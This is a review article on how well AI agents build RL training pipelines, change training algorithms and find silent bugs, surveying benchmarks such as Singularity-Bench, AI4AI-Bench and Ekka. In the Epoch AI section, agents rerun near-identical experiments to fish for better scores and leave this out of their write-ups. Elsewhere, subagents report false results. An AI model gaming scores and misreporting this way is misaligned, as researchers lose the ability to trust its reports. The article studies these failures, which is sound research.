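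An agent on a fixed budget would have had trouble reaching that result by RL alone. *ALFWorld-Qwen3-8B-GiGPO*, a model wckwan published in August 2026, was trained on the same games for 400 steps, which took 117 hours on four GPUs. At almost 18 minutes per training step, a full day on the same machine would allow only about 80 steps. The run used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives each step of an episode its own advantage, with later rewards discounted by 5% per step.

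### A search routine that solves every game

Chen and Chen show that ALFWorld doesn't require much looking around a room and reacting to what is there, so the final score of 93.28% may not mean that the model learned to do this. They wrote a script called Patrol that counts where each kind of object lies in the training games and visits the likeliest places first. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task. To clean a bowl, for example, it visits cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds the bowl in the third, takes it, cleans it and puts it away, in ten steps.

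Patrol solves all 134 unseen games in 9.7 steps on average. The hand-coded expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%, although it has access to hidden game state.

Trained models often don't need to read the observation, because at every step they also receive a list of the actions the game would accept. This list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that reads only the list also solves every game.

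Chen and Chen then tested published models with the observations blanked out, with false "take" actions added to the list, and with both changes at once. The table shows the percentage of unseen games solved:

| Policy | Normal | Observations blank | False actions in list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reading observations | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | – |
| Patrol, reading the list | 100.0 | – | 18.7 | – |
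| Qwen2.5-1.5B after GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model solves three-quarters of the games without seeing any observations. Its next action also depends little on whether the last one worked. When the researchers made 30% of its manipulations fail silently, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of games, because it usually detected the problem later, when the next action it needed was not available.

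The critique also has limits. The models' training included no false actions or silent failures, so they may have failed some tests because the situation was new to them. Chen and Chen also used a single run per game and did not test the model from Agent² RL-Bench. That model may have received its observations and actions in a different form.

The agent's pipeline did teach the model something, even if that was mainly a search routine, since the base model solved about 5% of the games and the trained one over 90%. But ALFWorld is a weak test of whether a pipeline is correct. If a bug deleted every observation from the prompt, the trained policy could still score around 75%, judging by the blank-observation test, and an agent that had started at 5% would have little reason to look for a fault. The task is also regular enough to suit SFT, because an agent could write something like Patrol and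 record its games to get as many correct demonstrations as it needed.

The usual training metrics might not reveal the problem either. Engineers often watch the policy's entropy to check that its reasoning stays varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues found in *RAGEN-2* that entropy can remain stable while a model falls back on fixed templates unrelated to its input. If a policy picks at random from the same four stock phrases for every prompt, its entropy is $\log 4\approx1.39$ on each one, the same as if it picked at random from four sensible responses to that prompt. Entropy measures variety for a single input, so it can't show whether the reasoning changes when the input does. Blanking the observations tests this more directly. Chen and Chen's full set of tests takes 15 to 40 minutes per model on one GPU.

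### DeepSearchQA and the success of supervised pipelines

On DeepSearchQA, where a model must answer questions by searching for information over several steps, the gain was only 2.75 points. Agent² RL-Bench describes this as within the noise of the evaluation. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly, two independent evaluations would each need about 1,600 questions to distinguish a 2.75-point difference clearly from chance. Keeping the best of several submissions would increase that number further.

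Online RL may have worked on ALFWorld because success takes about ten short actions and the game can check exactly whether the policy has reached the goal. A search task has longer observations and many more ways to go wrong, and a wrong final answer gives little information about which step caused it. This is a guess based on the tasks, since the two results differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

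On the other tasks, supervised pipelines produced the best models, much as they did in PostTrainBench, where agents were free to choose their method. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* describes this as a result "under fixed budgets". The result shows which method worked best in the time available, but not how often an agent could have built a working RL loop if it had no alternative.

### Swapping the driver

The April version also reports that changing the model driving the agent, while keeping the rest of the agent's software fixed, raised the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. An obvious reading is that some models can build online RL and others can't.

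However, an interactive pipeline tends to work well or not at all, so we can learn very little about the drivers from one run each. Suppose every driver has a 50% chance of getting the loop to work, which adds about 80 points, and otherwise gains nothing. If three drivers get one run each, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds and at least one fails. With six drivers, the chance is 97%. We should therefore expect a spread from near zero to 78 points even if the choice of driver makes no difference.

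The May revision is more cautious. Its abstract reports "large single-run differences across agent stacks", where a stack is an agent system and its driver. It no longer gives the 78-point figure or attributes the spread to the driver, and it concludes that agents can sometimes engineer online RL but that stable results remain rare.

If the difference is real, a few repeat runs would settle the question. If one driver succeeded in all four of its runs and another in none of its four, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because two equally good drivers would split four successes so unevenly only about 3% of the time.

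### When SFT is not allowed

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) removes the option of supervised training. In one of its six tasks, an agent has 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs to turn GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, into a better coding agent. The rules require policy-gradient RL, such as PPO or GRPO, and prohibit SFT and distillation. The agent has no internet access. It gets a minimal RL framework, 655 training tasks with automatic checks, and a program that runs the policy's commands in a sandbox, and it has to build the rest of the multi-turn loop itself.

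The score is the average success rate on 73 terminal tasks, which the agent may use for validation, and 100 hidden problems from SWE-bench Verified. Zhou and colleagues compared the agents with an expert recipe for the RL framework Miles, running on the same hardware for the same time:

| Who built the pipeline | Score | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained model) | 38.4% | – |
| Human experts (Miles) | 53.9% | – |
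| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 53.3% | $62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 53.0% | $11 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 51.7% | $85 |
| Seven runs with open-weight models | 39.2–44.2% | $1–22 |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex | 18.2% | $12 |

The three proprietary agents roughly matched the experts. By the published success rates, the policies from Opus 5.5 and Miles each solved 90 of the 173 tasks, with Miles slightly ahead on the terminal tasks and Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench. Each policy solved 18 tasks that the other missed.

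Each result also comes from a single run. The statistical tests compare the finished models, so they don't show whether the same agent would do as well on a second attempt. But three successes in three attempts are hard to dismiss as luck. If each agent had only a 30% chance of building a working pipeline, all three would succeed less than 3% of the time.

The result suggests that the May conclusion no longer holds for the strongest agents, although the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The later one used newer models, supplied part of the infrastructure and gave the agents no easier way to score well.

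### Faults in the agents' pipelines

The three successful agents dealt with several problems described in earlier sections. They all corrected for the numerical mismatch between generator and trainer, and kept their updates large enough that BF16 rounding did not erase them. They collected between 4,259 and 8,193 rollouts, compared with 3,840 for Miles, and submitted checkpoints after 60 to 98 updates.

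Opus 5.5 ran an asynchronous version of GRPO with truncated importance sampling, and used three of its four GPUs for rollouts. It froze the experts and trained only the 1.5 billion parameters on the model's dense path. GPT-6.1 Sol independently made the same choice. Training only these parameters cuts the optimizer's state from 360 GB to 18 GB, at 12 bytes per weight. It also reduces the weights sent to the generator after each update to a twentieth of the total, and Opus 5.5 sent them in about 0.8 seconds. The agent made 111 updates, tested checkpoints in six rounds on 56 tasks it had held back, and submitted a checkpoint from before the last one.

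Seven of the eight open-weight runs improved the model by 0.8 to 5.8 points, which is within the noise. Five of the eight had collected at least 1,870 rollouts, so a shortage of data was not their main problem. Most made too few effective updates, for reasons that Zhou and colleagues traced in each case:

- **Stopping too early.** Some agents submitted checkpoints after one to four training steps.
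- **Rounding.** Some updates were too small to change weights stored in BF16, as in one of the failed TRL configurations.
- **A learning rate stuck at an old value.** PyTorch saves the learning rate together with Adam's running averages. An agent that restarts training and loads the old optimizer state can therefore bring back an early learning rate without noticing, whatever its new configuration file contains.
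- **Missing expert weights.** The trainer updated the experts, but the agent didn't export them, so the submitted model still had the old ones. This is a weight-transfer fault at the very end of the pipeline, where comparing the saved file with the trainer's copy would catch it.

The program can keep running despite any of these faults. They leave a model that is close to the original and works about as well, so an agent could easily conclude that RL is just slow on the task. A simple test is to count how many weights in the submitted checkpoint differ from the base model's, and if almost none do, the reward curve is irrelevant.

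MiniMax M3 in Codex had the opposite problem. Its model changed a great deal and got worse, solving only 9% of the SWE-bench problems. The agent made 72 updates at a high learning rate, all on rollouts from the untrained policy, so the data became steadily more out of date. It also omitted the tool outputs from its training sequences. If the policy runs a test, reads an error message and edits line 40, the trainer has to compute the probability of that edit given the message. Without the message, it computes the probability in a context the policy never saw. Comparing the trainer's log-probabilities with the generator's before the first update should have revealed the mismatch.

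In Claude Code, the same model scored 39.2%, close to the untrained policy's score. One run in each isn't enough to tell whether Codex made the faulty design more likely or the agent happened to choose it.

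## Agents that change training algorithms and run the experiments

Many alignment experiments take a working pipeline and change how the model learns, for example by altering the reward or the loss. An agent can fail at the engineering, by writing code that doesn't do what the agent intended, or at the judgment, by correctly implementing the wrong change or misreading the results. Unit tests and better tools help with engineering, but they can't show whether an agent has picked a poor idea or given up too early on a good one.

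### Filling in missing functions

The easiest version of this work is writing a function that a paper already describes. For *LMR-BENCH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) made 28 such tasks from the code of 23 papers on language models. For each task, they deleted one or more functions and gave the agent the paper, the rest of the code and a description of what was missing. About three unit tests per task compare the agent's function with the original.

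Suppose the missing function sets the starting weights for the last layer of OpenAI's TL;DR reward model. An agent that misread the paper's formula in the way described earlier would write clean code that fails the test. A real pipeline would probably have no such test, and the agent would see only that the model had learned badly.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each passed the tests on 12 of the 28 tasks when they received the relevant text and code in one prompt, but only 9 and 10, respectively, when they worked as agents and had to find the material themselves. Yan and colleagues attribute 43% of the agents' errors to incomplete understanding of the problem. Typically, the agent understood the general idea but left out a detail the paper only implied, such as a stopping rule. Another 28% of errors came from fragile code, and 14% from overlooking constants or helper functions in other files. Most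 of these are engineering failures, because the papers already described what to build.

### Loss and reward design in 2025

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, has 20 tasks from 14 papers. The agent gets a working codebase without the idea or the code for the paper's main contribution, and has to find a method that does better than the original. It can use servers with eight GPUs each, and the longest tasks take up to 36 hours. A score of 0 corresponds to the baseline and 80 to the reference solution.

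One task comes from DAPO, the improved version of GRPO described earlier. If the evaluation includes the policy's entropy after RL, an agent would have to notice, as DAPO's team did, that the policy's answers become less varied, and then find a remedy such as a higher clipping bound.

The table shows the final scores, including those of Claude Sonnet 4 when it also received a hint that described the reference solution:

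| Type of task | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 with hint | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Software around a model | 36.6 | 21.0 | 60.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

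On loss and reward design, most agents failed at the engineering. GPT-5 went into a rapid loop as soon as training began and ended the run early. GLM-4.5 sometimes gave its tools the wrong parameters and stalled before training started, and Kimi K2 usually couldn't write correct code. Sonnet 4 did better mainly because it could start a training run and then wait for it.

The hint helps to separate the two kinds of failure, because an agent that has the solution doesn't need to invent one. According to Wu and colleagues, an experienced researcher who follows the hint can get about 80% of the score, but Sonnet 4 with the hint got only 22.7 on loss design and 15.1 on reward design. Most of its shortfall therefore came from implementation. If these scores include the benchmark's usual penalty for asking for a hint, the shortfall was somewhat smaller. On the data tasks, the hint lowered the agent's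 scores, because its own simple methods worked better than its faulty implementations of the reference solution.

Wu and colleagues also name four recurring failures. In one case, the agent showed bad judgment by killing a training run to look for something faster, although the run needed about 10 hours and the agent had 21 left. In another, the agent made an ordinary engineering mistake. It forgot that it had left an inference job running on a GPU, started training on the same machine and ran out of memory. Agents also chose slow inference software and, when asked to produce reasoning for training data, pasted the answers into stock phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step".

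These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old.

### AI4AI-Bench

By August 2026, agents could usually get a changed algorithm to run. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve the algorithm in each of ten research repositories, including ones for SFT, preference training and RL. The agent has four hours on one GPU and can run a quick test any number of times. It submits only code. The researchers then run this code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on an evaluation that the agent could not run.

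A submission that beats the original algorithm gets a score of

$$0.1+0.9\cdot\frac{x-x_b}{x^*-x_b}$$

where $x$ is its result, $x_b$ the original algorithm's result and $x^*$ the best possible one. (The formula uses the logarithm for one task.) Matching the original earns 0.1.

In one task, the original code trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with multi-turn GRPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent may change the boards, the reward, the way the pipeline collects rollouts and the update rule. The original solves 17% of 512 held-out boards. Chi and colleagues tested six models at different levels of reasoning effort, 29 configurations in all, with one attempt each:

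| Boards solved | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 88–100% | 8 |
| 55% | 1 |
| 18–27% | 8 |
| 0–15% | 6 |
| No usable model | 6 |

The agents with perfect scores turned to imitation learning. They generated many boards, labeled every step with the best move and ran SFT on the result. One also let the policy play and labeled each position it reached with the correct move, so that it could learn from its own mistakes. The instructions allowed this, and it made sense for a puzzle that a search program can solve, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know what a model learns from a particular reward.

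The six attempts without a usable model were engineering failures. Across all ten tasks, 19 of 290 attempts failed this way, with more on the Sokoban task than on any other. In eight of the 19, the agent left no working code. In the other 11, the code started its long run but did not produce a valid model, usually because it never saved one the evaluator could load.

Far more often, the code ran but the change didn't help. 124 attempts scored below 0.1. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. A language model sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only things such as training length, hyperparameters or the choice of checkpoint. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the 122 that changed how the model learns. Without the Sokoban task, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182.

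Chi and colleagues see this as a failure to diagnose. An expert would look at the entropy, the gradients or the spread of advantages, work out what was holding training back, and change that. Few agents did so. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The stronger models also changed the learning method more often, so some of the gap between 0.126 and 0.226 is probably due to their greater ability rather than the change of method. Some of the original algorithms were hard to beat. In 29 attempts, no agent raised the result by more than 1.1 points on the SFT task or 1.3 points on the distillation task. There is no human comparison, so we can't tell how much an expert would have gained in the same four hours.

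One agent found a silent bug in its own code. Its task was to prune a model, which means removing many of its weights while keeping its perplexity low. The original recipe reached a perplexity of 53, but the agent's first attempt scored 572. The agent traced this to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning code read data from layer 31 instead. Its final version, which also trained the model after pruning, reached about 13. The bug was easier to notice because 572 was obviously wrong, whereas a score of 50 would have looked like a small improvement.

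### Epoch AI's test of invention

In AI4AI-Bench, any improvement counts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) instead describes how the research group Epoch AI compared agents with a specific human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Roughly, the model sees feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, and training moves the predictions it makes without that feedback toward those it makes with it. Each token therefore gets its own learning signal, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

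GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to improve on, but no internet access. By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at similar running times the gain from the method itself was only 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The pipelines worked well enough for both agents to complete repeated training runs and get scores that could be compared with SDPO's. Owen and Bye blame the methods for the poor results, and Sol seems to have copied its methods from techniques it already knew. The poor results therefore look like a failure of judgment or invention, although a run can finish and still contain a bug that raises no error.

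Tests with newer models suggest that engineering was a problem too. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra implemented part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and abandoned it. The human result shows that SDPO works, so the likely causes of Fable 5.1's negative results are a bug, poor settings or experiments that were too short. The agent should have suspected its implementation before rejecting the method. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

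Both original write-ups overstated the results. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the metrics, while Sol's didn't mention them at all.

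The new mechanisms had little effect, but the write-ups also described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye could exclude the gains from reruns only because people had checked the agents' work. They argue that the need for such checks makes agents less useful for research.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents only a research question, whereas Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve. They took two questions from unpublished conference submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to review the agents' papers. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to design a detector for changes in the character of the data given to a tabular model. Claude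 Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits and rented GPUs for each question.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, some of them on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The only fault they couldn't fix was in the agent software, which the researchers patched. The agents also caught some errors that had not caused a crash. When a new result seemed to reverse the main finding of the tables project, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. In five cases, the main agent noticed that a subagent had reported false results. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

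The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas poorly. The personas agent had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on one after five hours because a quick test looked promising. The tables agent tried six approaches, mostly on data with artificial changes, and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

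Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. The agents never received an acceptance in 15 rounds of self-review, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. By contrast, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to scale one up.

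Unlike Epoch AI's agents, these agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. One possible reason is that repeating a run can raise a score but does little to persuade a reviewer.

The study covers only two questions, neither of them about RL, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper, so the agents could not just report that they had failed. Some of the researchers openly doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, which could have affected their interpretation. Most of the faults that the agents repaired had stopped the program, so their success is weaker evidence of how well they would handle faults that leave a pipeline running.

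### What the laboratories report

The AI companies describe a larger role for agents in their own work. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on its own, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, including to debug and optimize training systems and run experiments. Tokens generated per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, though this measures how much they use the model, not how much of its code they keep.

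Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI credited Sol's work on Luna with saving researchers several weeks. They also note that the models' safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), doesn't mention it. The system card states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage counts every decision equally, but in the tables project, the choice to stop looking for a detector affected the outcome more than the many choices about how to run each test. If people at Anthropic still make the few decisions of that kind, their influence on the research is greater than their share of the decisions.

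Independent studies also find agents most useful when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People in the pilot could decide when to change course, whereas *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents working alone on long projects. It found them very good at optimizing existing systems, but their performance was unstable and their ideas showed limited novelty.

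## Agents that diagnose silent faults

A silent fault gives an agent no error message to start from, so the agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can look for the cause. The most detailed evidence on finding the cause comes from work on inference frameworks. *Ekka* describes an agent system of the same name that runs a faulty framework beside a trusted one and looks for the first component where their calculations really diverge.

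### From a wrong total to an attention layer

Google's Gemma 3 scored nearly 30% lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when run in vLLM than in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and vLLM gave no warning. For one prompt, the model had to work out the total cost of some sandwiches, chips and cookies, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. In Transformers, it correctly answered $29. In vLLM, it got the price of the sandwiches right, then added 15 + 15 + 15 for the food and gave a total of $100.

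That answer contains no clue to the cause, which took developers three months to find, according to a summary of *Ekka*. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers should use sliding-window attention, meaning they attend only to nearby text, but vLLM applied the window to every layer.

Ekka handles such a bug in four steps:

1. It runs the same prompt through both frameworks and records the output of every component, in order.
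2. An agent pairs up equivalent components. Names can mislead it. Both frameworks have a component called `RotaryEmbedding`, but one computes a set of rotations and the other applies them. The agent can therefore look up the code, and a validator makes it give a reason for every component it leaves unpaired.
3. The agent writes code that puts the paired outputs into the same form. For example, Transformers may produce three matrices with widths of 1,024, 512 and 512 where vLLM produces one with a width of 2,048, so the agent joins the three.
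4. Ekka computes an error ratio for each pair and looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high.

The ratio is

$$R=\frac{\|X_T-Y_R\|}{\|X_R-Y_R\|+\epsilon}$$

where $X_T$ is the output of the suspect framework, $X_R$ the output of the reference at the same low precision, $Y_R$ the output of the reference at full precision, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The denominator measures how much error rounding alone causes, so a correct component has a ratio near 1. If rounding moves the reference's output by 0.02 and the suspect output is off by 0.34, the ratio is 17.

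That was the ratio for Gemma 3's attention operation. In tests on correct components, at least 99% of the ratios were below 1.41, and Ekka treats anything above 1.5 as suspicious. After a real fault, the ratio stays high in later components because they inherit the error. If the ratio is high for only one component, the agent's code has usually compared the wrong numbers.

### Seventeen bugs and two coding agents

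Ekka's developers tested it on 17 real silent bugs from vLLM and SGLang. In each run, Ekka named three suspect components, and the run counted as correct if the faulty one was among them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Ekka was correct on 80% of first attempts and found 15 of the 17 bugs within five attempts, at about $30 per case.

Two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, got the same model, the original bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the problem. Their first-attempt scores were 28 and 34 points lower. The developers also compared two models on nine of the bugs:

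| System | Sonnet 4.5: first attempt | Sonnet 4.5: within five | Haiku 4.5: first attempt | Haiku 4.5: within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 84% | 8 of 9 | 67% | 7 of 9 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60% | 6 of 9 | 31% | 6 of 9 |
| OpenCode | 48% | 6 of 9 | 27% | 5 of 9 |

With Ekka's procedure, the weaker model did at least as well as the stronger model without it. On the Gemma 3 bug, Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all five attempts with Ekka, one of five with Mini-SWE-Agent and none with OpenCode. The plain agents often got sidetracked by irrelevant code. Both models are more than a year old, so the gap between Ekka and the plain agents may be smaller with current models.

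A reference alone is not enough. When the developers removed the tools and worked examples that help the agent line up outputs, but still gave it the correct pairs of components, first-attempt accuracy on the nine bugs fell from 84% to 39%, below both plain agents. A bad comparison produces differences unrelated to the bug, and these can be worse than no comparison.

Ekka also found the causes of four open bug reports within a month, and the frameworks' developers confirmed all four. The causes included a missing start token in Gemma 3 and a wrong normalization step in an image generator. Another, a faulty attention kernel that affected Qwen 2, is also among the 17. In each case someone had already reported bad output, so these successes don't show that an agent would have noticed the problem unprompted.

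All 17 bugs are in the model code or the kernels, which account for about half of the silent errors the developers studied. Ekka is less suited to faults in scheduling or concurrency, because these may leave no stable difference to trace. Some of the weight-transfer faults described earlier are of this kind.

### What can serve as a reference in RL

An agent with a reference can look for where two outputs first differ without knowing what the right output is. Every component it checks narrows the search. The verl run that exposed the DeepSpeed bug helped for the same reason. But Ekka's comparison depends on both frameworks having the same weights and prompt, so that a lasting difference larger than rounding error has to come from the code.

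An RL run generates its own training data, so after a hundred steps any two runs differ everywhere, whether or not one of them is faulty.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often faults in the data passed between the environment and the trainer go undetected. They corrupted this data in four simulated control tasks without language models, for example by replacing an observation with the previous one or setting a reward to zero. Unless every value was wrong, checking the learning curve caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing runs with ten fault-free seeds caught at most 21%. On Pendulum, one of the four tasks, changing a single value moved the final score by a median of 15 points, compared with a standard deviation of 11 points between seeds.

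The logged score can also be badly wrong. When Gou and Lu set every Pendulum reward to zero, the log showed a return of 0, which is the best possible score on that task. The policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Gou and Lu got much better results by logging every step at both the environment and the trainer, then comparing the two logs. This "step ledger" detected all 585 faulty runs they tried it on and located the first wrong value in each. It raised no false alarms, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3% to the training time. The perfect score is expected, because each fault was by definition a difference between the environment's side and the trainer's. The ledger can't detect a mistake inside the environment or in the trainer's loss function.

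A language model pipeline could keep a similar ledger of the tokens, masks, rewards and weight versions that the generator sends and the trainer uses. This ledger would have caught MiniMax M3's missing tool outputs on the first rollout, but not Google's misplaced penalty if the grader received exactly the text that the pipeline sent. An agent can find that kind of fault only if it has a statement of what the grader is supposed to receive.

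For faults in the loss or the optimizer, an agent can save the rollouts, rewards and weights from one step and remove randomness from that point on. It can then run the saved batch through both the pipeline and a slow, simple implementation at full precision, and compare the advantages, loss and gradients in that order. Ekka's error ratio would be meaningful again because both programs have the same input.

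Another option is to repeat a run exactly and compare the final weights. Gou and Lu did this on one machine with deterministic training, comparing faulty runs with a fault-free run from the same seed. The weights differed in 888 of 900 cases, and in none of 72 runs with a change that should not affect training, such as a one-millisecond delay. With a language model, this test needs deterministic kernels, such as the batch-invariant ones. It can show only that a change had an effect, so it is useful for checking changes that should have none.

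Some faults appear only in large models, where every experiment is expensive. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller models that reproduced faults from large RL runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, using 50% to 87.5% fewer chips. An agent could run many more tests on such a model. A task with a known best policy can also replace a reference run, as in Hugging Face's toy task, where the best policy is to give the shortest possible response.

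### OpenAI's tests on its own bugs

OpenAI has tested its models on faults from its own research. Its first test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consisted of internal research and engineering bottlenecks that had each delayed a project by at least a day. OpenAI dropped it in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some of the problems were not solvable under the test conditions. Low scores in earlier system cards could therefore partly reflect unsolvable problems. For example, if a quarter of the problems were unsolvable, a model that solved 60% of the others would score only 45%. A higher score from a newer model would still indicate progress.

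The replacement, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better on it than GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol and scored 78.05% (32 of 41). With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. The score is below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

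This is the best evidence that agents can find difficult faults in real research code. It is less clear how well this applies to silent faults in RL, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the bugs raised an error or involved RL. Researchers had also noticed and solved all of these bugs, so the test leaves out any that nobody caught.

Six of the evaluation's tasks are closer to the problem in this field. They require the model to rediscover misaligned behavior or a bad training environment from a real experiment without being told what to look for. If the six are part of the 41, a model could fail all of them and still score 85%.

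### Planted faults in ordinary machine learning code

Testers who plant faults themselves know what an agent should find. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent insert bugs into 22 working machine learning projects, mostly supervised tasks from Kaggle competitions. A second agent then had to repair the code without seeing the original or a description of the bugs. A repair counted as complete only if the project's score returned to at least 99% of its original value and a judge confirmed that the agent had fixed every bug.

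| Bugs per project | Opus 5.5: all fixed | Opus 5.5: score recovered | Sonnet 5.5: all fixed | Sonnet 5.5: score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 32% | 88% | 27% | 86% |
| 10 | 14% | 92% | 32% | 86% |
| 23–60 | 9% | 78% | 0% | 64% |

The fall from 95% to 9% sounds worse than it is, because one missed bug makes a repair incomplete. An agent with an 80% chance of fixing each bug would completely repair 33% of projects with five bugs and 11% of those with ten, close to Opus 5.5's results.

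The gap between the columns matters more for research. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the original score on average but fixed every bug in only 14% of projects. An agent can raise a score by improving other parts of the code while a bug stays in place. In the single-bug projects, Opus 5.5's repaired versions ranked at the 57th percentile of the Kaggle leaderboards on average, compared with the 49th for the original code. A good score is enough for someone who just wants a good classifier, but a leftover bug can reverse the result of a comparison between two training methods.

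Wu and colleagues found that how hard a bug was to fix depended most on how visible it was. Agents least often fixed the bugs that a judge rated most realistic. These typically looked like ordinary design choices, such as badly chosen label smoothing or discarding too many negative examples. SFT and RL on other damaged projects raised the share of single-bug projects that Qwen3.5-9B completely repaired from 14% to 73%.

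Faults in RL code would probably be harder to diagnose. The projects in BuggyMLE run quickly and give stable scores, and each planted change had to crash the program or clearly lower the score, by more than three standard deviations where the normal variation was known. Many of the RL faults described in earlier sections would not have met that requirement.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tests diagnosis without any code to run. In each of its 1,877 synthetic tasks, the model sees a broken training configuration with excerpts from its logs, and has to name the fault and correct the settings. In some tasks the most striking log line is misleading. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.68 out of 1. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.31 to 0.83 on the hard tasks after SFT on 1,200 solved examples, so a small model can learn a fixed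 catalog of faults. But the model never has to decide which experiment to run, which is most of the work of diagnosing a real silent fault.

### What a test on RL code would need

No public test seems to measure whether agents can find faults planted in RL training code for language models, or historical faults restored to it. The nearest substitute is the faults that agents introduced themselves in Singularity-Bench. Many agents submitted their models without noticing these faults.

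A test could draw on the bugs described earlier, many of which have a known cause and a published fix. Verma's index lists several more traps as silent, such as a reward function that returns nothing, which is then counted as zero. But agents may have been trained on the public fixes, so the test's designers should plant the same kinds of mistake in different code. They should include faults in the reward, the loss, the weight transfer and the data that the trainer receives, since each requires different checks.

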